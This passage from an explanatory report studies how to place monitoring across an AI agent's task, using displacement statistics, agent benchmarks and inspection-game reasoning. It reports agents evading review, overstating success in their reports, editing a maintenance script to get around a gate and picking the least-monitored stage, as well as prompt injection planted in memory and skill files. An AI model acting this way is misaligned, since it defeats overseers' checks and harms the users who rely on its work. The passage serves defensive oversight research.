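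The comparison group's total can also hide different trends at different stages. Suppose the other department's 200 violations were 120 at the acting stage and 80 at the reporting stage, and the later 220 were 120 and 100. Its reporting violations would have grown by 25% without any gate. The company should then have expected 50 reporting violations instead of 44, and the displaced share would fall from 16% to about 8%. Comparing each stage separately avoids this error.

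The counts in the example are also small enough for chance to matter. If violations occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the displaced share runs from about −18% (a diffusion of benefits) to 50%, so the company couldn't tell from these data whether its gate had displaced anything.

The quotient becomes unstable when the control has little effect. If acting-stage violations had fallen only to 85, three fewer than expected, the same 11 extra false reports would give a quotient of −3.7. If they had risen to 95, the quotient would be +1.6, which would look like a large diffusion of benefits even though both kinds of violation increased. Bowers and Johnson therefore say that analysts can attribute displacement to a control only if crime fell in the guarded area.

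Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, treats the quotient as a descriptive measure. The study covered five public housing sites undergoing redevelopment. Around the two sites in Washington, D.C., the quotients suggested a diffusion of benefits whichever areas and periods Cahill used. In Milwaukee the results were mixed, and some suggested displacement. An analyst who picked the area and period after seeing counts like Milwaukee's could support either conclusion, so a company should choose its stages and dates in advance.

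The COPS Office also advises choosing a displacement area that offenders have a plausible reason to use and that is roughly in proportion to the guarded one. For the database gate, edits to the maintenance script are a better choice than all file edits in the company, because a few extra bad scripts would be hard to detect among thousands of unrelated edits.

### What existing data on agents can show

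In AgentS4D, the office-task benchmark described earlier, nearly all unsafe runs left evidence at two or more of the seven checkpoints, and 86.73% left evidence at three or more. Checking only the delivered result would have missed 818 unsafe runs that left no evidence there. Of these, 649 completed the task and left evidence in tool use, contact with outside services or stored state.

These figures give good reason to log every stage, but they don't measure displacement. Zhou and colleagues did not add a defense that they could switch on and off. The malicious content was also fixed before each run, so the attacker could not respond to a block. The checkpoint labels are approximate, and people did not validate them.

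Evidence of poor judgment about authority and evidence of poor planning appeared in the same run 1.55 times as often as chance would predict. The first failure may have led to the second, in which case a check on authority would also improve planning. Or some planted instructions may have been persuasive enough to cause both failures. Only an experiment that adds the check could distinguish these explanations.

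*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that persist between tasks. In these attacks, malicious content enters an agent's memory, a reusable skill file or another lasting store, and later affects a harmless request. The study recorded how far each attack progressed, from no contact with the content to a completed violation.

Attacks succeeded at similar rates against two of the systems, 10.08% for the OpenCode harness with Qwen 3.7 Plus and 10.81% for Hermes Agent with Kimi K3. But failed attacks ended at different points. With OpenCode, they most often ended after the agent had only encountered the malicious content. With Hermes, they more often ended after the content had influenced the agent's work, or after the agent had attempted an unsafe action without evident success. Hermes therefore came closer to harm in more of its apparently safe runs. This difference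 isn't displacement, because the two systems used different models and harnesses.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues came closer to the necessary experiment. They ran 279 attacks on Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, then repeated them with one part of the attack removed. The full attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. When they cleaned the stored content before the later request, the success rate fell to 1.8%.

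Cleaning the store resembles a control on stored state, and the paired cases make it fairly clear that the cleaning caused the fall in successes of the planted attack. However, the comparison counts only those successes, so it can't show whether other violations increased. Displacement would also be unlikely in this test because the later request was harmless and, once the malicious content was gone, the agent had no reason to pursue the attacker's goal in another way.

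*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on six phases of a harness's operation, including installing extensions, storing memory and recovering from an incident. Attacks on the initial configuration were the most successful in all three harnesses tested. A developer could use such results to find weak points before adding a check, and should treat those weaknesses as pre-existing unless they worsen once the check is in place.

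The attacks in all three benchmarks were planted, so their success rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. A language-model review of 8,600 real coding sessions found much lower rates. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent weakening a review or monitoring process without permission, and about 2% contained a severe overstatement of success. Many of the sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection behind several of the earlier figures on plans and reports.

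Even with real sessions, comparing those with a check to those without can be misleading. Agents can evade review only where it exists, so evasion will be more common in sessions with review rules even if the rules cause no extra harm. In the 8,600 sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules. Users who write strict rules may also give their agents riskier work.

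Some of the experiments described earlier varied a defense, but they do not settle whether misbehavior was displaced or already there. The gate that Sankar and colleagues tested also prevented most ordinary tasks from succeeding, and Thaman's comparison of defenses could not rule out partial displacement.

### Randomizing one check

The company could test its own gate with the randomized comparison suggested at the start, running each cleanup on a copy of the database with the gate on or off. It would not need a separate comparison department, because the two groups would differ only in the gate and by chance. Violations at other stages with the gate off are residual misbehavior. If there are more of these violations with the gate on than chance would explain, the excess is either displacement or new misbehavior that the gate caused without a matching fall in violations at the acting stage.

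Both groups need identical logs. Because the gate logs forbidden commands, it should also run silently in the other group, logging the commands it would have blocked but letting them proceed. People who check the reports should not know which group a report came from. If the agent mentions a refusal in its report, an assistant can remove that sentence before the review.

The logs should also cover places that users seldom look, because an agent may leave a credential out of its visible reply but expose it in a log file. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, checked for leaks by placing unique strings in configuration and credential files and searching several kinds of output for them. The company could likewise plant a few recognizable customer records and see where they end up.

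To separate new violations from old ones, the researchers in the same study had their office assistants answer each prompt twice, once with memory and once without, and excluded cases in which both answers contained a violation. The company could do the same by running each cleanup with and without the gate.

A comparison of paired runs, one with the gate and one without, would also have to count the pairs in which only the run without the gate has a false report. Suppose an agent writes a false report in 30% of runs, whether or not there is a gate. By chance alone, 21% of pairs will have a false report only in the run with the gate (0.3 × 0.7), and another 21% will have one only in the run without it. The difference between these two shares estimates the gate's effect, which in this case is zero. Counting only the first group would wrongly attribute the false reports in 21% of pairs to the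 gate.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to hold the rest of a task constant. An agent worked through queues of ten items, such as files to delete, and the seventh item was always off limits. The queues came in pairs that differed in the third item, which resembled the restricted item in one queue and was ordinary in the other. A program identified violations from the agent's tool calls, so no language model had to judge them. The researchers recorded their design and analysis in a time-stamped file before they collected the data for their main tests.

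A plan made in advance is especially useful when testing for displacement, because misbehavior could move to many places. If the company compares 20 kinds of violation at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one apparent increase even if the gate displaces nothing.

### Measuring total harm

Adding up the violations at each stage would count some failures more than once. One wrongful deletion might involve a bad plan, a bad script and a false report, which would count as three violations. A gate that blocked the deletion might leave the plan and the report unchanged, so the total would fall only from three to two even though the gate had prevented the main damage.

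The company should therefore measure harm by its results and use the stages to find the cause. It could compare each final database with a correctly cleaned copy and count the wrong records that remain and the right ones that are missing. It should do this after the nightly maintenance script has run, or it will miss deletions that the agent delayed. It should measure false reports separately, for example by the hours an employee would lose by relying on them. The company should decide how much weight to give each kind of harm before the test, because if it has paid for a gate, it may be tempted to decide afterward that false reports are minor.

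How often an agent warns about a risk is a poor measure of how often it avoids harm. *HarnessRisk* found that GLM-5.2 on the OpenClaw harness explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so at least 46.9% of runs included both a warning and a successful attack. The company should also report how many cleanups the agent finished, since a gate that stops nearly all work will reduce harm without making the agent any safer.

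### How many tasks the test needs

Severe violations are rare in ordinary work, so the test has to be large. If 2% of cleanups end in a seriously false report without the gate, the company would need about 3,800 cleanups in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. With harder tasks, where the rate might rise from 20% to 30%, about 290 in each group would be enough. But the choice model suggests that displacement is greater when honest work is hard, so a result from hard tasks could overstate the problem in everyday use. The company could run hard tasks first to find out whether displacement happens, then use a representative sample to estimate how much occurs in everyday use.

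Many versions of one task provide less information than the same number of different tasks. Zhou and colleagues built their 328 cases from 76 office tasks and calculated margins of error by resampling the tasks instead of individual runs. For the same reason, 3,800 cleanups of one database would be weak evidence of how the gate works on other databases.

### Testing again after retraining

A test on a fixed model can detect rerouting but not selection, so the company should repeat the test whenever it retrains the agent on work done under the gate. Suppose the gate adds 4 false reports per 1,000 cleanups before retraining and 20 afterward. Pooling the two tests would give an average of 12, which is wrong for both models and hides the increase.

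Retraining can change an agent for many reasons, so the company would also need a second copy for the two-model comparison described earlier. This copy should train for the same length of time on similar work done without the gate, and both should be tested on cleanups that were in neither training set. One copy of each kind may not be enough, because training runs can vary so much.

Randomly assigning the gate to individual tasks can't detect changes in how employees use it. If approvals leave an employee less time to read reports, this will affect reports from both groups, and the two groups will look alike. To measure that effect, the company could assign the gate to whole teams and let them change their own settings. It would need many teams, since 1,000 cleanups by one team show only that team's habits.

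## How should monitoring be distributed across an agent's task?

How a company should distribute monitoring depends mainly on whether checking one stage would push misbehavior into another. If it wouldn't, the company should review the stage where violations do the most harm in total. If the agent tends to misbehave wherever oversight is weakest, the company should spread its reviews across the stages at random. But random reviews do worse than always reviewing the same stage if an agent blocked at one stage can continue and try another.

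### One review per run

Suppose the company can review only one stage of each database cleanup. An undetected violation does 10 units of harm at the acting stage, 6 in a stored file and 4 in the final report. For simplicity, a review always catches a violation at the stage it covers and prevents the harm.

If misbehavior stays put, the company needs to know only how common it is at each stage. Say that violations occur at the acting stage in 5% of runs, in stored files in 2% and in reports in 1%. Without reviews, the expected harm per run is:

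*(0.05 × 10) + (0.02 × 6) + (0.01 × 4) = 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.66*

Reviewing the acting stage removes the largest of these amounts, so the company should review it every time. That leaves 0.16 units per run.

This plan does badly if the agent picks the stage where a violation does the most expected harm, given the chance of a review. The agent would edit the maintenance script instead of running a forbidden database command, and would do 6 units of harm. Giving each stage an equal share of the reviews is even worse, because a forbidden command would then escape review two times out of three, for an expected harm of 6.7 units.

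The company can do better by drawing the stage at random with unequal probabilities. If it reviews a stage with probability *p*, a violation there does an expected harm of *harm × (1 − p)*. Whenever this amount is higher at one stage than at the others, moving some reviews to that stage lowers the worst case. The best plan therefore makes the amounts equal:

*10(1 − p₁) = 6(1 − p₂) = 4(1 − p₃) = H*

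This gives *p₁ = 1 − H/10*, and likewise for the other two. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so:

*3 − H(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1*

Solving this gives *H* ≈ 3.9. The company should review the acting stage in 61.3% of runs, stored files in 35.5% and the report in 3.2%. The report needs a few reviews because an unchecked false report would do 4 units of harm, slightly more than 3.9.

If misbehavior doesn't move to other stages, this mixed plan leaves 0.31 units of harm per run, almost twice as much as always reviewing the acting stage. But the mixed plan's figure stays the same if violations do move, because they occur in 8% of runs and each does an expected 3.9 units of harm whichever stage it happens in.

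The displaced share shows which plan is better. If the company always reviews the acting stage and some of the blocked violations reappear in stored files, the expected harm per run is:

*0.16 + (0.05 × 6 × displaced share)*

This reaches 0.31 when the displaced share is about 50%. Below that share, always reviewing the acting stage is better than the mixed plan. In the earlier choice model, the displaced share was 11% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, so a company with mostly easy tasks would have little reason to spread its reviews.

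### Inspection games and security games

The equalizing rule comes from game theory. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic readings under a nuclear test ban. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. In the simplest version, no fixed plan is stable, because one side would always gain by changing its choice. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), both sides choose at random in the only equilibrium, so some violations continue.

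In one such game, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days. The smuggler gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, which ends the game. By the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/3. A smuggler who acts on the first day then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. One who waits can act without risk on the second day if the inspector has already used the inspection, which also gives an average gain of 1/3.

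If the penalty for getting caught were 9 instead of 1, the average gain would fall to 1/11 with the same single inspection. Penalties can therefore make up for scarce inspections, but only if they affect the other side's choices, and they may not affect those of an agent that starts each task afresh.

The example also shows that a quota is dangerous if the agent can tell when the company has used up its reviews for the day, because it can then misbehave freely until the next morning. Von Stengel shows that an inspector can do better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. That result also depends on the penalty.

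Similar reasoning applies to places in security games, where a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on such games. One schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns air marshals to US flights.

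*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast way to find the best coverage. The method adds coverage to the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one, then adds coverage to both, and so on. In the database example, reviewing the acting stage in 40% of runs lowers its expected harm from 10 to 6, the same as for stored files. Raising that to 60% and reviewing stored files in 33.3% of runs lowers both to 4, the same as for the report. The company spreads the last 6.7% of its reviews over all three stages, which lowers the expected harm at each to 3.9.

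The company could publish its monitoring probabilities, provided that the agent, unlike the polluters who could predict the EPA's sampling days, can't predict the draw for a particular run. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best plan against an attacker who has studied the defense is also a best reply when the attacker hasn't seen it, as long as guards can always choose to cover fewer targets.

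### Where random reviews do worse

The mixed plan protects against an agent that commits one violation per run and stops when a reviewer catches it. The table compares the plans when the agent behaves differently. The first row gives the average harm over all runs, and the other rows give the expected harm in a run where the agent misbehaves.

| What the agent does | Always review acting | Mixed plan | Equal shares |
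|---|---|---|---|
| Violates at the fixed rates above | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Picks the least protected stage | 6 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Picks a stage, then tries another if blocked | 6 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Violates at all three stages | 10 | 11.6 | 13.3 |

The third row matters most for agents because they often keep trying after a block. With only one review per run, an agent that is blocked can infer that nobody will check the other stages. Under the mixed plan, an agent that starts with a forbidden command does 10 units of harm in 38.7% of runs. In the other 61.3%, the reviewer blocks the command and the agent then does 6 units of harm by editing the maintenance script. The average harm is about 7.5 units, so the company would be better off always reviewing the acting stage.

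Inspection games avoid this problem because getting caught ends the game. The company could do the same by ending the run after a serious violation, as Anthropic does in its test environments, or it could review every remaining stage of that run. With either response, a false alarm wastes more work.

The last row is also realistic, since nearly all unsafe runs in the office-task benchmark left evidence at two or more checkpoints. If the agent misbehaves at every stage, the company should review the stage with the greatest harm. Korzhyk and colleagues likewise found that many of their results fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once.

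The example also assumes the agent is trying to do as much harm as possible, but a real agent is more likely to be trying to finish its task. If a forbidden command, an edited script and a false report would all serve that purpose equally well, it would choose whichever the company reviews least, regardless of the harm. The company could therefore review each stage in close to a third of runs, with the report reviewed slightly less often than the other two. The agent would then choose the false report, for an expected harm of about 2.7. But if the company had misjudged the agent and it preferred forbidden commands, the expected harm would be close to 6.7. Under the mixed plan, the expected harm is 3.9 whichever stage the agent prefers.

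Real reviews also miss violations. If reviewers catch only half of the forbidden commands, the expected harm at the acting stage becomes *10(1 − 0.5p₁)*. The best plan then spends 91% of reviews on that stage and none on the report, and the worst-case expected harm rises from 3.9 to 5.5. A less reliable check can therefore need a larger share of the budget, and improving it may help more than moving reviews between stages. Red teams, which attack systems to test them, have found that monitors can miss much more when someone is trying to evade them.

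### Checking every action

A developer can try to check everything instead of choosing among stages. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a system should check that every access to every object is authorized, a principle they called complete mediation. They also advised being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval. An employee takes that kind of shortcut by telling the harness to always allow a certain command.

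Complete mediation, which checks every action, is the most direct answer to displacement because it leaves the agent no unguarded route. Its main drawback is that small error rates add up. Anthropic's two-step classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors are independent, a task with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. With the quick first step alone, which blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, the chance would be 99%.

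Delays add up too, and if people make the decisions, approval fatigue makes their later decisions less reliable. Complete mediation is therefore practical mainly for automated checks. Even then, it works only if the developer has found every route, and auto mode's exemption for project files shows how easily a route can go unchecked.

Another approach is to check the agent only when it is about to take an action that nobody can undo. This needs far fewer checks, so each can be slower and more careful. It may also make displacement less harmful, because the company should be able to repair violations that happen at unchecked steps.

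It is hard to decide in advance which actions can't be undone. A change to a file may be easy to reverse until a server runs the file that night. A series of small, reversible edits can also add up to damage that takes weeks to find.

Developers can reduce the problem by making more actions reversible. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, most wrongful deletions no longer need approval in advance. *AGENTWARD*, the security design by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to memory. When a memory update looks doubtful, the system can keep it for the current session only, so a bad note doesn't carry over into later tasks. The design also requires each layer to make its own decision, even if an earlier layer has allowed the action. Different layers use different methods, so one trick is less likely to defeat them all. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype to show that the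 design is feasible, but it doesn't show how much harm the design prevents.

Reviewing the outcome at the end takes even less work. Comparing the finished database with a correctly cleaned copy takes one check, doesn't slow the agent down and catches a wrongful deletion whichever route the agent took. But it comes too late to prevent damage, so it depends on the company being able to repair it. It also can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the database, such as leaked customer records. Outside a test, the company seldom has a correct copy, so it has to use rules such as "no account closed within seven years is missing", which will sometimes flag a legitimate deletion.

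Random sampling costs the least per run, but a company that reviews 5% of runs will miss about 95% of violations, so sampling alone is a poor defense against a single catastrophic deletion. It works better against frequent, moderate harms. Because the runs are chosen at random, the company can also estimate how common violations are at each stage, which it needs to know to place its other checks.

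### A comparison of single-stage and multi-stage defenses

Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *S^3*, tested how well a check at one stage protects against problems that enter at another. Their agent, which used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did simulated household jobs with 15 tools for actions such as pouring water or turning on an appliance. Each test combined a harmless job, such as moving a book to a table, with a hazard, such as pouring water onto a television.

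The researchers introduced the hazard at one of six points: the user's request, the agent's memory, its plan, its choice of tool, its environment during an action, or the result that a tool returned. They tested six defenses, each designed for one of these points. They also tested two existing multi-layer systems, LlamaFirewall and SafeHarness, and their own system, S³. In S³, a separate guard agent runs the check designed for each point and tries to repair the problem so that the harmless task can continue.

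The table gives the hazard's lowest and highest success rates across the six entry points. The last column is the share of tests in which the agent finished the harmless job and avoided the hazard, averaged over the six.

| What the defense checks | Hazard succeeded | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% to 100% | 14.6% |
| User's request | 39.3% to 100% | 23.0% |
| Memory | 0% to 100% | 31.7% |
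| Plan | 0% to 91.1% | 60.6% |
| Chosen tool call | 0% to 97.8% | 75.7% |
| Surroundings after each action | 0% to 2.2% | 70.1% |
| Tool results | 0% to 100% | 20.4% |
| Several points (LlamaFirewall) | 14.8% to 95.6% | 24.2% |
| Several points (SafeHarness) | 2.2% to 91.1% | 26.1% |
| All six points (S³) | 0% | 99.6% |

Most single-stage defenses failed badly against at least one hazard. This is a gap in coverage rather than displacement, because the researchers chose in advance where each hazard would occur.

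The check on the surroundings after each action is an exception. It let the hazard succeed in at most 2.2% of tests, almost as good as the multi-stage system, S³, because it looked for harm and could repair it, for example by turning off the appliance and removing the water. This supports checking outcomes, at least where someone can reverse the damage quickly. S³'s clearest advantage was in finishing the task. When the hazard changed the agent's choice of tool, the agent finished safely in only 4.4% of tests with this check, compared with 97.8% with S³.

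Early checks can keep an agent working on the user's task when later checks can't. A planted instruction sometimes made the agent abandon that task. Checking the chosen tool call stopped the harmful action, but by then the agent had already lost track of the task.

Repair also mattered in S³. With its recovery module switched off, the system still detected every hazard, but at most 14.8% of tests finished safely for each point of entry. When the hazard had already changed the surroundings, detection without repair didn't prevent any harm.

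The full system used simple rules to skip unnecessary checks, and it ran the guard agent 10 to 16 times per task. Without those rules, the guard agent ran 25 to 37 times per task and was no better at stopping hazards. So a developer may be able to cover every stage without fully reviewing every step. Xiao and colleagues did not report how long the checks took.

These results probably overstate how well S³ would work elsewhere. The researchers wrote some of the safety rules to fit the hazards in the test, and warn that such rules may miss unfamiliar hazards. In a separate test, the finished checks raised no false alarms, but the harmless cases were easy to recognize, such as microwaving a pizza when the hazard was microwaving a credit card. Judging by the percentages, some hazards were tested only 45 times, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

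### Auditing, live monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Automated tests don't show whether people can do the reviewing a design assigns them. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent by setting its instructions and limits before a run, monitoring it during the run, and auditing it afterward.

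An audit of the final result can miss a flawed method. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

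The same could happen in the database cleanup. An agent that never opened the retention policy might guess a seven-year limit and delete the right accounts. The final database would be correct, but at a company with a ten-year limit, the same guess would delete accounts that should have been kept.

Auditing the whole process takes much more work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. A company can't expect an employee to read that much for every routine task.

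Monitoring during the run leaves time to intervene, but the reviewer has to keep up with the agent. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signals that would reveal a serious problem, instead of a scrolling log. The lead researcher in the laboratory used a graph of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, and if they don't, the researcher can see at a glance that there is a mistake.

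Even a good signal misses some problems. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph. In the cleanup, a running count of deletions, grouped by the year each account closed, would immediately expose a misread policy, but it wouldn't reveal an edit to the maintenance script.

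Steering prevents some problems. A company can restrict which folders an agent may open, limit its tool calls or explain the method it should follow. But someone has to anticipate what could go wrong. In a small experiment, the laboratory compared short instructions with ones that spelled out the steps. The agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. The team also worried that the detailed instructions helped the agent so much that its success no longer showed whether it was competent.

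Passi and Singh argue that builders and employers often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the information, time or authority to prevent them. They also point out that people find it harder to stay alert when an agent is usually right. The study describes one laboratory in detail, supported by interviews, and doesn't measure which form of oversight prevents the most harm. Its evidence best supports the narrower claim that adding a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer can't tell what the agent has done.

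### A plan for the database cleanup

The company can combine designs, because automated checks and human reviews take very different amounts of effort. It should start by removing access the agent doesn't need. The cleanup doesn't require access to the maintenance script, so taking away the agent's permission to edit it is less work and more reliable than reviewing the edits.

Automated checks can then cover every command and file change. Most of these checks should only keep a record, and only actions that nobody could undo should wait for approval. After the nightly script runs, an automated check of the finished database can look for missing accounts in every cleanup.

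Human reviews remain scarce, so the company should allocate them using the worked example. At first, it might assign 90% to the acting stage and 5% each to stored files and reports, choosing the runs at random. If misbehavior doesn't move between stages, this raises the expected harm from 0.16 to 0.20 per run. But it lets the company find out whether misbehavior has moved, because reviewing only the acting stage would never reveal a rise elsewhere.

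Over 10,000 cleanups, the company would review stored files 500 times and should find about 10 violations if the rate is still 2%. If half of the violations blocked at the acting stage had moved to the stored files, the rate would be 4.5% and reviewers would find about 22. The mixed plan becomes the better choice at roughly that point, if the company ends a run when it catches a serious violation. The company should confirm the cause of the rise with the randomized test described earlier before moving its reviewers.
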